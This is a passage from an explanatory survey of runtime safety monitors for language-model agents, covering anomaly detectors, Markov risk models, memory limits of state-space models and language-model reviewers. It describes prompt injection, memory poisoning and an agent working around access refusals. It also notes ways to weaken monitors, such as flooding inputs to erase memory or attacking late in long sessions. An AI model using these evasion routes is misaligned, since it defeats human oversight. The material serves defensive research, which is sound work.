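The network uses hₜ to predict a probability for every possible next event, and the monitor scores the actual next event in the same way as before. DeepLog, a 2017 system for ordinary computer logs, made this approach well known. It used recent log entries to predict what kind of entry would come next, and raised an alarm if the actual entry was not among the most likely candidates. A network like this can learn that a login is normal after an approval and odd after a refusal. But it has to store all its information about the past in h, which has a fixed size, and older information tends to fade as new events arrive. Later *state-space models* also compress the past into a fixed-size vector, but their updates are designed to preserve information for longer.

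A network that predicts only the kind of event also can't distinguish an agent's database query for a published budget from one for someone's medical records, because both are the same kind of event.

### Compressing a run and rebuilding it

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that can use the content of events as well as their order. One part of the network compresses a run into a short list of numbers, and another part rebuilds the run from that list. Because the network is trained only on harmless runs, it should rebuild similar runs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the difference between the original run and the rebuilt version.

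Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, apply this to systems where several agents work together. One autoencoder takes as input how long each agent ran, how many tokens it used and similar figures. Another takes the agents' text, after a separate model has converted each message into numbers that represent its meaning. A third combines the compressed versions of both. They trained the autoencoders on logs from over 2,000 harmless runs of each application and tested them on 200 logs per application, half of which were harmless.

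Their anomalies came from two sources. They injected attacks by hiding instructions in the user's request (*direct prompt injection*) or in a web page (*indirect prompt injection*), or by planting false information in the agents' database (*memory poisoning*). They also built two applications around questions likely to provoke hallucinations or biased answers, so these errors weren't planted but didn't arise in ordinary use either. The table gives results for the combined autoencoder and for LogBERT, an existing detector that learns the usual sequence of log entries. LogBERT isn't a recurrent network, but its results show how well a model of event sequences can perform alone.

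| Failure | LumiMAS recall | LumiMAS false alarms | LogBERT recall | LogBERT false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 94% | 6% | 97% | 5% |
| Direct prompt injection | 84% | 24% | 87% | 72% |
| Memory poisoning | 61% | 65% | 86% | 40% |
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 42% | 41% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 89% | 87% |

The indirect injection lured agents into following one deceptive link after another, which changed the sequence of events, and LogBERT detected it almost every time. Hallucination and bias mostly change what the agents write, and LogBERT did about as well as guessing on them. LumiMAS did better on both, though it still missed about a third of the cases. On memory poisoning, LumiMAS flagged a larger share of the harmless runs than of the poisoned ones. The text-only autoencoder did better, with 71% recall and 28% false alarms, so adding more kinds of data can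 make a detector worse.

LumiMAS's clearest advantage is speed. It takes 0.06 seconds on average to judge a run, about 148 times faster than the fastest method in the comparison that used a language model. GPT-4o, reading the agents' inputs and outputs, caught 93% of the biased runs with 11% false alarms, but it flagged 87% of the harmless runs in the indirect injection test.

For these results, Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders on harmless runs but chose the alarm threshold using a validation set in which half the runs were failures. A developer who has never seen the failure in question would have to set the threshold without such examples.

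LumiMAS can't directly check whether the agents are doing the task they were given. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) adds that check for single agents. One network turns the task into 128 numbers, and another does the same for the agent's planned steps, read in order. Training moves each task's numbers closer to those of its own plan and further from those of other tasks' plans. The second network must also learn to rebuild the plan from its 128 numbers. Training only to match tasks with plans gave an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and the best possible score is 1). Training only to rebuild plans gave 0.75, and training on both gave 0.92.

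Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 harmless plans. For most of the tests with known answers, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into other harmless plans, such as searching for apps to download in the middle of changing a phone contract. Trajectory Guard caught 91% of these corrupted plans with a precision of 94%, or roughly 50 false alarms among the 1,000 harmless plans. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps of a plan into one list of numbers reached an F1 of at most 0.69, because averaging dilutes a single bad step, as it does surprise in a long run.

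In Advani's tests on two outside collections, it also caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 multi-agent failures from Who&When, which records where real systems went wrong. Neither test included harmless runs, so the results don't measure the false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Trajectory Guard checks a plan in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 for the language models that Advani called over the internet. The best of those models was slightly more accurate on the corrupted plans, with an F1 of 0.95. Trajectory Guard's F1 drops from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with 11 or more, a length the spending agent reaches in less than two and a half minutes. The score drops because 128 numbers can't hold all the details of a longer plan, so valid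 steps start to look wrong.

### Graphs of who did what for whom

A *graph* can directly connect the spending agent's discovery of the password to its use, even though the two are 6,650 steps apart in a list of events. Each event is a node, and an edge joins two events when one directly affects the other, for example because an agent delegated a job or used an earlier result. If the log records that the login used the password from event 9,050, an edge connects those two events, however much happened in between. Wang and colleagues found that many logging methods record such links inconsistently, and without them the graph shows little more than the order of events.

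*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on graphs of this kind. One network processes the details of each step, including the agent's role, the tool and whether the step succeeded, and another processes the shape of the graph. Both train on altered copies of harmless runs. Some copies change only details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two independent steps. Others break one regularity, for example by making an agent do a job outside its role or by extending a series of retries. The networks learn to place the first kind of copy close to the original and the second kind far from it.

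Skynet then sorts the harmless runs into 150 groups, because normal work comes in many forms. If z(G) is the list of numbers for a new run and cₖ is the centre of group k, the score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

Using one centre for all normal work, instead of grouping it, cut recall from 95% to 66% at the same false-alarm rate, because a boundary wide enough to include every kind of harmless run also includes many bad ones.

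Unlike LumiMAS and Trajectory Guard, Skynet sets its threshold from harmless runs alone. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 4,494 harmless runs of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping in simulated environments. They tested it on 562 more and on 808 anomalies from three public collections: 111 runs in which testers had tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, 200 failures without an attacker, and 497 runs with a mixture of attacks and the agents' own errors. Skynet caught 89.4% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 5 of the 562 harmless runs (0.89%). A standard graph autoencoder caught 86.9% with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Guardian, an earlier detector for multi-agent systems, had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% but caught only half of the anomalies.

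These are the best figures of any detector in this section, but they may be inflated. All the harmless runs came from one collection and all the anomalies from others, so a detector could score well partly by recognizing which collection a run came from. Skynet had perfect recall on two of the three collections, including on failures as varied as hallucinations and inefficient plans, but this would be more convincing if harmless runs from those collections had also been tested and raised no alarms. Results also vary between training runs. In a separate experiment on the same data, the full system caught 94.8% of the anomalies, five percentage points more than in the main test.

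Skynet takes 0.08 seconds on average to score a finished run and usually 0.1 seconds or less to update the score after a new step. The largest graphs in the speed test had 121 nodes, while the spending agent's graph would have 20,000.

### Estimating the risk of something specific

All these detectors measure how unfamiliar a run is. If someone has defined which states are unsafe, a learned Markov model can provide a more useful measure by estimating how likely the agent is to reach one from its current state.

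Take the refusal rule from the spending agent's case. Suppose past runs show that while a refusal is outstanding, each new event has a 1% chance of being an unapproved attempt and a 4% chance of being an approval, which ends the danger. The other 95% of the time, the refusal stays outstanding. If r is the probability that the agent eventually breaks the rule, then

r = 0.01 + 0.95r

so r = 0.2. The chance that it does so within the next ten events is 0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 8%. A monitor that tolerates a risk of 10% would raise an alarm if it considered the whole future and stay silent if it considered only ten events. Either way, the estimate is available as soon as the website refuses access, long before any violation.

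*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one state to another. A domain expert defines the states by choosing a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. When the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

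In a test with a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o mini, the unmonitored agent behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed its task in 59%. When the monitor stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90%, the unsafe share dropped to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. At least 87% of runs ended with neither an unsafe outcome nor a completed task. Warning the agent at the same threshold instead of stopping it worked much better, with 14% of runs unsafe and 48% of tasks completed. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds because the monitor can calculate the risk for every state in advance.

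Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated self-driving car, which didn't use a language model. With the threshold at 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of a traffic violation up to 15.8 seconds ahead, although in one scenario the warning came 0.01 seconds ahead. Their longest warning, 38.7 seconds, needed a threshold of 70%, at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

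Given enough past runs, the method has a mathematical guarantee that its estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. This takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving model and, under the stronger version of the guarantee, up to 100,000 for the household model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the models they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the expert chose the right states. If the danger depends on something the expert left out, such as how the agent got its password, more data won't correct the estimate.

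*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) addresses two further problems. The monitor may not see the true state of the system, and it may have seen some states very rarely. The paper uses a *hidden Markov model*, which treats each observation as imperfect evidence about the underlying state, and learns a range of probabilities for each move between states instead of a single value. If only two past runs passed through a state, both without harm, simple counting puts the risk there at zero, while a range might still allow 40%. The monitor reports the highest risk over a set number of steps that is possible with probabilities in those ranges.

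This makes the monitor tend to overestimate risk. In a simulated encounter between two robots, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while a model with probability ranges nearly always overestimated it. Skurka and colleagues prove that the ranges shrink to the true probabilities as the number of sampled runs goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the model has the same states as the real system, and learning requires training runs in which those states are visible. A simulator can provide such runs, but nobody has a complete list of the states of a language-model agent on the open web.

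The experiments suggest that the assumption matters. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the variables in a snakes-and-ladders game, even the cautious monitor underestimated the risk in some cases. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learning method they tried produced results far from the ideal, and on one with 21,520 states, the learning did not finish in 12 hours. They tested the method on aircraft, robots and a board game, so it is unknown how well it would work on language-model agents.

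### Unusual and unsafe

Most detectors never get a definition of an unsafe state. They have to hope that unsafe behaviour looks unusual, and it often doesn't.

Suppose that on the third day the spending agent finds a town that publishes its budget only as photographs of printed pages, and writes a program to read them. This is good work, but it gets a high anomaly score because no earlier run has done it. If the research group had trained its detector on an agent that habitually worked around refusals, the probabilities in the earlier example might be reversed, with 0.8 for trying another route and 0.02 for asking a person. Working around the refusal would then score 0.22 and asking permission 3.91, so the detector would raise an alarm when the agent behaved properly.

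Surprise measures only how rare an event is in harmless runs. Judging whether the event is evidence of misconduct also requires knowing how common it is in unsafe runs. Suppose that one event in a thousand involves a document in Basque, in harmless and unsafe runs alike. Such an event has a surprise of 6.9, but it isn't evidence of misconduct. Suppose also that the agent tries another route after 2% of refusals in harmless runs and 60% in unsafe ones. Trying another route has a surprise of only 3.9, yet it is 30 times as common after refusals in unsafe runs. A detector trained only on harmless runs can't take the 60% into account, so it ranks the Basque document as more suspicious.

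In experiments, these detectors also do worse on failures that resemble normal activity. Skynet caught every run in which an agent carried out a malicious tool's instructions, but only 74% of indirect prompt injections and 76% of the agents' own errors in the mixed collection. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs look the most like harmless ones, and recommend adding checks that read the content. Solomon and colleagues give a similar explanation for LumiMAS's poor results on bias, which is that biased and unbiased runs leave much the same log if the bias comes from the language model's own training.

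An anomaly score is therefore more useful for choosing what to review than for choosing what to block. A reviewer who finds that a high-scoring run was harmless can add it to the training data, so that similar work scores lower next time. Common misconduct needs a different check because it never ranks near the top. Before training, a developer can run the refusal rule over the old logs to find workarounds, however common they are, and leave those runs out of the baseline.

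## How much of the past a monitor can keep

When the spending agent downloads the payments table at event 15,700, the refusal that makes the download a violation is 11,488 events old. A monitor can raise an alarm only if something it stored at event 4,212 still affects its verdict. The *memory horizon* is how many events back a fact can lie and still have that effect. It depends mainly on the kind of memory the monitor has:

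| Memory | What it holds after event 4,212 | When it loses the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton | The payments table is barred | When a person approves access |
| Counter over the last 1,000 events | The number of recent refusals | At event 5,212 |
| Recurrent vector | A fixed list of numbers that every event can change | Gradually, at a rate that depends on the model and on later events |
| Explicit record | A table entry with the resource, the event number and any approval | When a program or model deletes or overwrites the entry |

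The refusal rule's automaton stores one fact about each resource without loss for the whole run, using less than two bits per resource. But it records only what its designer chose to track. If the research group later needs the wording of the website's refusal, the automaton will show only that the website is "barred".

A sliding-window counter adds each new event and subtracts each event that leaves the window, so its total is always exact and unaffected by earlier events. This suits a limit such as 30 refusals per 1,000 events. But the window would have to cover 11,489 events to include both the refusal and the download. It would then contain about 115 refusals, and the total wouldn't show that one of them concerned the payments table.

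A recurrent vector is not guaranteed to keep any particular fact. An explicit record is stored outside the model, where a person, a program or a language model can read it. If ordinary code updates the record by a fixed rule, the record and code together form a large automaton that can grow as the agent encounters new resources. Its answers are exact only if the entries and the rule are correct.

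### Keeping a record or rereading the log

A language model could also reread the log for each decision instead of keeping a record. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, tested when a record works better. They generated logs in which different offices grant, withdraw and restore services' permission to write to resources such as databases. A lower-ranked office can't overrule a higher one. Some permissions expire, and others depend on group membership. At the end, a model has to say whether a particular service may write to a particular resource.

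Each test used a pair of logs that differed only in the order of the deciding events or in one detail of them, so the correct answer was yes for one log and no for the other. To build the record, Qwen2.5-14B (a fairly small language model) turned each log line into a structured update. It read each line separately and got 35,743 of 35,744 right. Ordinary code then applied the access rules. The table shows how often various models answered correctly, averaged over the yes and no cases so that guessing scores 50%.

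| Model giving the answer | Events in the log | Rereading the log | Reading the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 256 | 64% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 256 | 85% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 256 | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,024 | 55% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,024 | 87% | 99% |

Guo and Guo define a reader's *operational horizon* as the log length at which reading the record instead of the log raises accuracy by ten percentage points. For QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B it is 256 events or fewer. For gpt-oss-120b it is around 1,024, although a second run at that length showed a gain of only nine points. On a separate set of logs about export shipments, gpt-oss-120b scored 98% on 256 events but only 72% on 1,024, compared with 100% when it read the record. The spending agent produces 1,024 events in less than four hours. A stronger model might read much longer logs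 accurately, so these horizons apply only to the models tested.

Reading the record also took fewer tokens than reading the log. At 1,024 events, gpt-oss-120b used about 1,300 tokens per answer with the record and 28,000 with the log. But building the record took one language model call per event, so it reduces total computation only if the monitor makes many decisions from the same log.

The models were bad at keeping the record themselves. When Guo and Guo asked Qwen2.5-14B to rewrite its summary of the permissions every 16 events, its answers were no better than chance by event 256. Only 8 of 80 final summaries mentioned the service and resource in question, because the model had dropped entries it judged inactive. It still had room for them, since the final summaries used 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. Even when the model received correctly structured updates and only had to apply them,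 it scored 59%.

Having code apply the rules works better, but somebody has to specify them precisely. Guo and Guo gave the written policy and the format of the updates to a separate coding agent, and the program it wrote disagreed with their own on 257 of 2,000 test logs. All the disagreements arose because the format included a "reconfirmation" of a permission but left undefined whether this restored a permission that an office had withdrawn. Once that was settled, the two programs agreed on all 2,000 logs.

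A record of recent log lines is much easier to build because nobody has to specify any rules, but it can fail very quickly. Suppose the security office withdraws a service's permission, and a lower-ranked operations desk then issues four grants, which have no effect. A record of the last four lines about that service now contains only the grants. Guo and Guo prove that if the security office was equally likely to have granted or withdrawn permission, no reader of those lines can do better than guessing whether the service has permission. In their tests, such records were wrong exactly half the time, while keeping the last line that changed each permission produced no errors.

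Some mistakes in the record last longer than others. If the language model misses a grant, the next valid decision about the same permission replaces the wrong entry. If it misreads a powerless grant as coming from the security office, no decision from a lower-ranked office can correct the entry. Guo and Guo simulated a decision by the highest-ranked office followed by events that should have had no effect. Their parser got the rank wrong 6% of the time and also made some other errors. The final answer was wrong in 24% of cases after two such events and in 70% after 32. A converter that wrongly records an approval would leave the spending agent's payments table open until the next refusal.

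A record also has to be large enough. If it has room for C entries and deletes one at random whenever a new one arrives, an entry survives N arrivals with probability (1 − 1/C)ᴺ. With room for 100 entries, the chance of surviving 200 arrivals is about 13%. But the minimum size of an exact memory can be small. For 6 services, 4 resources and 4 groups, Guo and Guo calculate that it is 110 bits if permissions don't expire, and at most 281 bits if they can last up to 275 events. By comparison, a log of 256 events takes about 7,000 tokens. The minimum doesn't grow with the log as long as there is a limit on how far ahead permissions can expire. For the spending agent, a table of 60 rows would hold the 60 refusals that need a person's approval.

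An offline reviewer may not need a record. Guo and Guo also kept the whole log and, once they knew the question, selected every line that could affect the answer. With those lines, two small models, Qwen2.5-14B and phi-4, scored 78% and 89% at 256 events, about as well as with the record. An online monitor can use this method only if it still has those lines.

These results come from artificial logs with known access rules, and the designers of the record knew what kind of question it would be used to answer. A record designed for the refusal rule would have no column for the password that the spending agent found at event 9,050. Recurrent models are attractive because nobody has to choose the columns in advance.

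### How a state-space model forgets

In a common kind of state-space model, the update for each number in the model's vector is

hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) cₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old value, hₜ is the new value, and cₜ is the *input term*, which the model calculates from the current event. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains, so the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the input term.

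Suppose cₜ is 1 when a website refuses the agent and 0 otherwise, a is 0.99, and h starts at 0. A refusal raises h to 0.01. The next ordinary event lowers it to 0.0099 and the one after that to 0.0098. Repeating the update gives

hₜ = aᵗ h₀ + (1 − a)(cₜ + a cₜ₋₁ + a² cₜ₋₂ + …)

where h₀ is the starting value, so an event k steps back has aᵏ times the weight it had when it arrived. If an event stops mattering when its remaining share falls to ε, the memory horizon is the k for which aᵏ = ε. Taking logarithms gives

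k = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/a)

With ε = 0.01, the horizons are:

| a | Memory horizon | Time for the spending agent | Share of the refusal left at the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 228 events | 49 minutes | Less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.99 | 458 events | 1.6 hours | Less than 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 0.999 | 4,603 events | 16.6 hours | 0.001% |

The 1% cut-off is a convention, since later layers of a network can amplify values below it. But no realistic amount of amplification would recover the refusal when a is 0.98 or 0.99.

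For h to keep 1% of the refusal until the download, a would have to be about 0.9996. Each refusal would then add only 0.0004 to h when it arrived, and h would behave like an average over roughly 2,500 events, about 25 of them refusals. It would measure how often websites had recently refused the agent, with hardly any trace of one particular refusal. A real model has many such numbers, and some could respond to different resources or kinds of event, but it would still need one that responded to the right refusal and changed very slowly afterwards.

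A *selective* state-space model such as Mamba can manage this more easily, because it lets a depend on the event. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, analyse a version in which

aₜ = exp(−λΔₜ)

where λ is a fixed decay rate and Δₜ is a *timescale* that the model calculates from the current event. A large Δₜ makes aₜ small, so the event replaces most of the old value. A Δₜ close to zero leaves the old value almost unchanged.

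Suppose the model has learned to set a to 0.1 for the refusal of a private page and to 0.99999 for everything else. The refusal raises h from 0 to 0.9, and 89% of that value remains at the download if no similar refusal comes in between. The remaining share is the product of all the later values of a, so the horizon formula no longer gives a single number for the model. One event with a = 0.01 would erase 99% of the old value, so anyone who controls the agent's inputs might also be able to shorten the monitor's memory.

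Numerical precision sets a further limit. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.999 rounds to 1. Humphries and Midgley found that this happened to the slowest-changing numbers in one of their models, and they note that their guarantees don't cover the affected updates.

### What stability theorems guarantee

The simplest guarantee is that the state stays within fixed limits. If the input term always lies between −M and M, and h starts in that range, then h stays there, because an average of two numbers lies between them. This is true no matter how long the run is or how a changes from event to event. So the state won't keep growing over the spending agent's three days until every event raises an alarm.

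A stronger property is *fading memory*, which Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua formalised in 1985 for systems that turn an input signal into an output signal. Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues (2026), in *State-space fading memory*, define it for systems with an internal state. They compare two runs of the same system, one with starting state x(0), input u and output y, the other with x′(0), u′ and y′. The system has fading memory if at every time t

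|y(t) − y′(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x′(0)|, t) + γ(largest value of w(t − s) |u(s) − u′(s)| for s from 0 to t)

The term with β accounts for the difference in starting states and shrinks to zero over time. The function γ starts at zero and increases. The *memory kernel* w(t − s) gives a weight between 0 and 1 to an input difference of age t − s. This weight never rises with age and approaches zero. For the simple averaging filter τ dy/dt = −y + u, where τ sets the speed, the kernel can be exp(−(t − s)/2τ).

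If a safety monitor with fading memory scores two logs that are identical except that one contains the refusal at event 4,212, the two scores are guaranteed to become more and more alike. But under the refusal rule, they should stay different until someone approves access. The three-state automaton doesn't have fading memory, because its barred state can last forever. The kernel, as Bainier and colleagues note, is only an upper limit on the influence of old inputs, so a system with fading memory may forget even faster than the kernel implies.

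A system whose rules don't change over time provably has fading memory if its inputs are bounded and it is *incrementally input-to-state stable*, meaning that the states of any two runs converge, up to a difference set by the largest difference between their inputs. A weighted average has this property if the weight a on its previous state is fixed below 1. A selective model may lack it if a can come arbitrarily close to 1, because no single kernel would then limit how long a difference lasts.

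Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, address the selective case. In a selective model, an event both sets the rates at which the state changes and supplies new input. They treat these two roles separately and use *passivity*, a concept from control theory. A passive system has a stored quantity, called energy by analogy with physics, that can rise only by as much as the inputs supply.

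Their theorems have different assumptions:

- If the system also loses energy at a sufficient rate, then without new input its state shrinks exponentially, whatever allowed sequence of rates the events set.
- If a suitable stability condition holds for all allowed rates, the size of the inputs limits the size of the state once the effect of the starting state has faded.
- If one quadratic formula for the energy works for every allowed sequence of rates, forgetting can be irreversible. Once part of the state has no energy, no later choice of rates can make it affect the output again.

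Under the last condition, a login couldn't bring back a refusal that had reached that point. Zubić and Scaramuzza call the assumption strong and don't claim that every Mamba model meets it.

They also tested whether making the state more stable improves predictions. They trained forecasting models with a penalty for violating a related stability condition, using seven datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use, and four forecast lengths for each. Violations fell by about 92% in all 28 combinations, and the error on undisturbed data changed by less than 0.018%. But when they added noise, spikes or gaps to the data, the more stable models were no more accurate. Stability alone is also not enough for a monitor, because one whose state is always zero would be perfectly stable but would never raise an alarm.

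### How far a small change can move the state

Harmless differences in wording or formatting can change the numbers a monitor calculates from a log. Humphries and Midgley prove a limit on how far such changes can move one number in a selective model's state. They compare two runs with the same starting value, which lies between −M and M. The limit uses three quantities:

- **η** is the largest difference between the two runs' input terms at any event.
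- **M** is the largest absolute value that the input term can take in the changed run.
- **ρ** limits the difference in timescale. At every event, the larger timescale is at most e^ρ times the smaller.

The two values of h then never differ by more than

E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

This holds for logs of any length. The key step is that changing the timescale by a factor of up to e^ρ changes a by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a). An event that has little weight in the average therefore also has little room to cause an error. If gₜ is the difference between the two runs after event t, this leads to

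gₜ ≤ a gₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)E

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old difference and E. Since the difference starts at zero, it can never exceed E.

Suppose ρ = 0.1, M = 1 and η = 0. The timescale can then change by about 10.5% at each event, and h can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The limit is 2(e^0.1 − 1) = 0.210, while two unrelated values of h could differ by as much as 2. Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose difference comes arbitrarily close to η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), which is 0.100 here. No limit based only on ρ, M and η could therefore be lower than 0.100, so theirs is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

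An earlier limit by Cao and colleagues measured the change in timescale as a difference rather than a ratio. This limit grew with the length of the log unless the timescale had a minimum value. One of the models that Humphries and Midgley trained had a proven minimum of only about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to stop the growth on any log they tried.

The new limit works well for a single number but badly for a whole *block*, the layer of a Mamba model that combines many such numbers with other calculations. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock-market data and calculated a proven limit on how far a small change in a block's input could move its output. They then searched for the changes that moved the output most. The proven limits were between 306,000 and 3.23 million times as large as the effects they found.

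The search may have missed the worst changes, so the true limit lies between the effect it found and the calculated limit. Most of that gap comes from requiring one guarantee for every possible input. A limit calculated around one known input was at most 12.7 times the effect found, for sufficiently small changes. A developer may therefore learn more by checking whether verdicts on particular logs are stable than by trying to certify the monitor for all logs.

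Neither calculation is informative when a single event changes completely. Replacing a refusal with a successful download can make η as large as 2M, and the limit then allows the state to move across its entire range. A safety monitor should react strongly to that change anyway.

### Disturbance and evidence fade together

A monitor should ignore small disturbances but remember real evidence, and a model with a fixed a treats both in the same way. In a simpler update, h = a × old h + input, a new event of size 1 initially adds 1 to the state. If something also shifts every input by up to δ in the same direction, the shifts add up to at most

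δ(1 + a + a² + …) = δ/(1 − a)

For shifts of 0.001, this gives:

| a | Memory horizon | Most that the shifts can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 events | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 458 events | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 events | 1 |

At a = 0.999, the shifts can add as much as a new event does, which is 100 times what is left of an event at the edge of the horizon. Multiplying the inputs by 1 − a, as in the weighted average, doesn't help because it shrinks the evidence by the same factor. After 11,488 events, the refusal can outweigh the worst possible shifts only if δ is less than a¹¹⁴⁸⁸(1 − a), which is at most about 0.00003 for any a.

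Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses the same calculation to certify a classifier. The update is xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ, where x is a list of numbers, u is the input, and A and B are matrices. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and define ‖B‖ in the same way. If ‖A‖ < 1, the system is *contracting*, and shifts of up to δ in each input can't move any number in the state by more than

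δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

If even the largest possible movement can't push an example across the classifier's threshold, the example is certified against all such shifts.

Thapliyal tested this on a small linear classifier for toxic comments, adding a penalty during training whenever ‖A‖ exceeded 1. The share of correctly classified comments that could be certified rose from 41% to 59% for shifts of 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 26% for shifts of 0.001. Dropping a letter from a word causes an average shift well above 0.0001, so a certificate at that size doesn't cover ordinary typing errors.

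The paper also claims that contraction is necessary for a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the input. This claim is too strong. Suppose a memory holds two numbers. At each step, before new input arrives, the first becomes twice the old value of the second, and the second resets to zero. Then ‖A‖ is 2, so the update isn't a contraction, but disturbances can't build up because every input disappears after two further steps.

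Thapliyal then used a larger model with a similar penalty to detect *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The proof doesn't cover this detector. It caught 517 of 520 harmful instructions in a collection called AdvBench and 395 of 400 in another called HarmBench. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, caught all 520 in AdvBench and 398 in HarmBench. It used only the average of the numbers that represented each prompt's words, which contains no information about their order, so these tests didn't require remembering a sequence. The state-space detector was also vulnerable to attackers who adapted their prompts to it.

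Logistic regression on an average is easy to certify, contrary to Thapliyal's argument that certification is the advantage of the state-space approach over this simpler classifier. If every input number shifts by at most δ, the average shifts by at most δ, and the score before conversion to a probability changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

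If a developer knows in advance which fact a monitor must keep, combining a recurrent model with an explicit record can avoid much of the conflict between stability and memory. Code can keep the table of refusals and add a field to each new event that shows whether the agent is contacting a resource that has refused it, with no approval since. At event 15,700, the recurrent model would then receive the old refusal as part of the current event, so its own memory could cover just the last few hundred events.

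## Having language models read the log

A field that marks unapproved attempts works only if a program can recognise refusals and approvals. Sometimes this requires understanding something a person wrote hours earlier. Suppose that on the first morning, a member of the research group tells the spending agent to reset the administrator password if the group's database locks up again. Thirty hours later, the agent resets an administrator password. The same command can be an authorised repair if the database belongs to the group, or an intrusion if it belongs to the ministry or if nobody had made the request.

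A *language-model reviewer* is a language model that reads part or all of a trajectory and judges it. It can check a command against the user's request even if nobody has listed the permitted commands in advance. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how much the request matters in *ScopeJudge*. They ran agents on security-testing tasks where the quickest route to the goal broke a limit in the user's request, such as a ban on touching a certain host. Five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, labelled all 4,897 tool calls, and a majority judged 7.7% of them to be violations. Eight language models then judged each call from the information available before it ran.

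Given only a general policy, the models had a median recall of 0.5%. When they also saw the request, they caught between 60% and 94% of the violations. The table gives recall and then precision for three of the models.

| What the reviewer sees besides the proposed call | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | 0% / 0% | 2% / 55% | 0.5% / 40% |
| Policy and request | 79% / 40% | 94% / 39% | 81% / 42% |
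| Policy, request and earlier calls | 87% / 50% | 86% / 45% | 43% / 58% |
| Everything so far, including the agent's reasoning | 86% / 53% | 84% / 46% | 44% / 58% |

Adding the earlier calls improved GLM-5.2's results on both measures but cut Sonnet's recall almost in half, so more context doesn't always help. The best reviewer had an F1 of 0.66, while one penetration tester judged against the other four averaged 0.78. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, and their longest trajectory had 170 calls, less than 1% of the number of the spending agent's events.

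A reviewer that sees only the request and the final reply is much cheaper to run, but the share of errors it flags can be misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single errors in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of error left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these errors, but it hadn't detected the errors. Its input was the same as for the clean runs, so it would have flagged those at the same rate. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these errors and none of 100 clean runs.

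Reviewers also need to see the inputs to each step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a model had to find the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. It picked the right step 28% of the time with the full record and 16% with only the outputs.

### Reading everything at once

If the trajectory fits in the reviewer's context window, the simplest method is to provide all of it. This leaves nothing out, but the reviewer can still miss things. *Classifier Context Rot*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, added up to 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work before transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts.

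Models were worst at detecting attacks in the middle of a transcript. A model that answered without extended reasoning caught only 5% of attacks that came after 500,000 harmless tokens and were followed by 100,000 more. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. An agent could exploit this weakness by waiting until late in a session to attack.

Reminding the reviewer after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. Checking more often also helped, because the reviewer then saw the attack while it was still recent. Frequent checks get expensive if each one starts from the beginning of the log. Checking a one-million-token log every 100,000 tokens, for example, means reading 5.5 million tokens in total.

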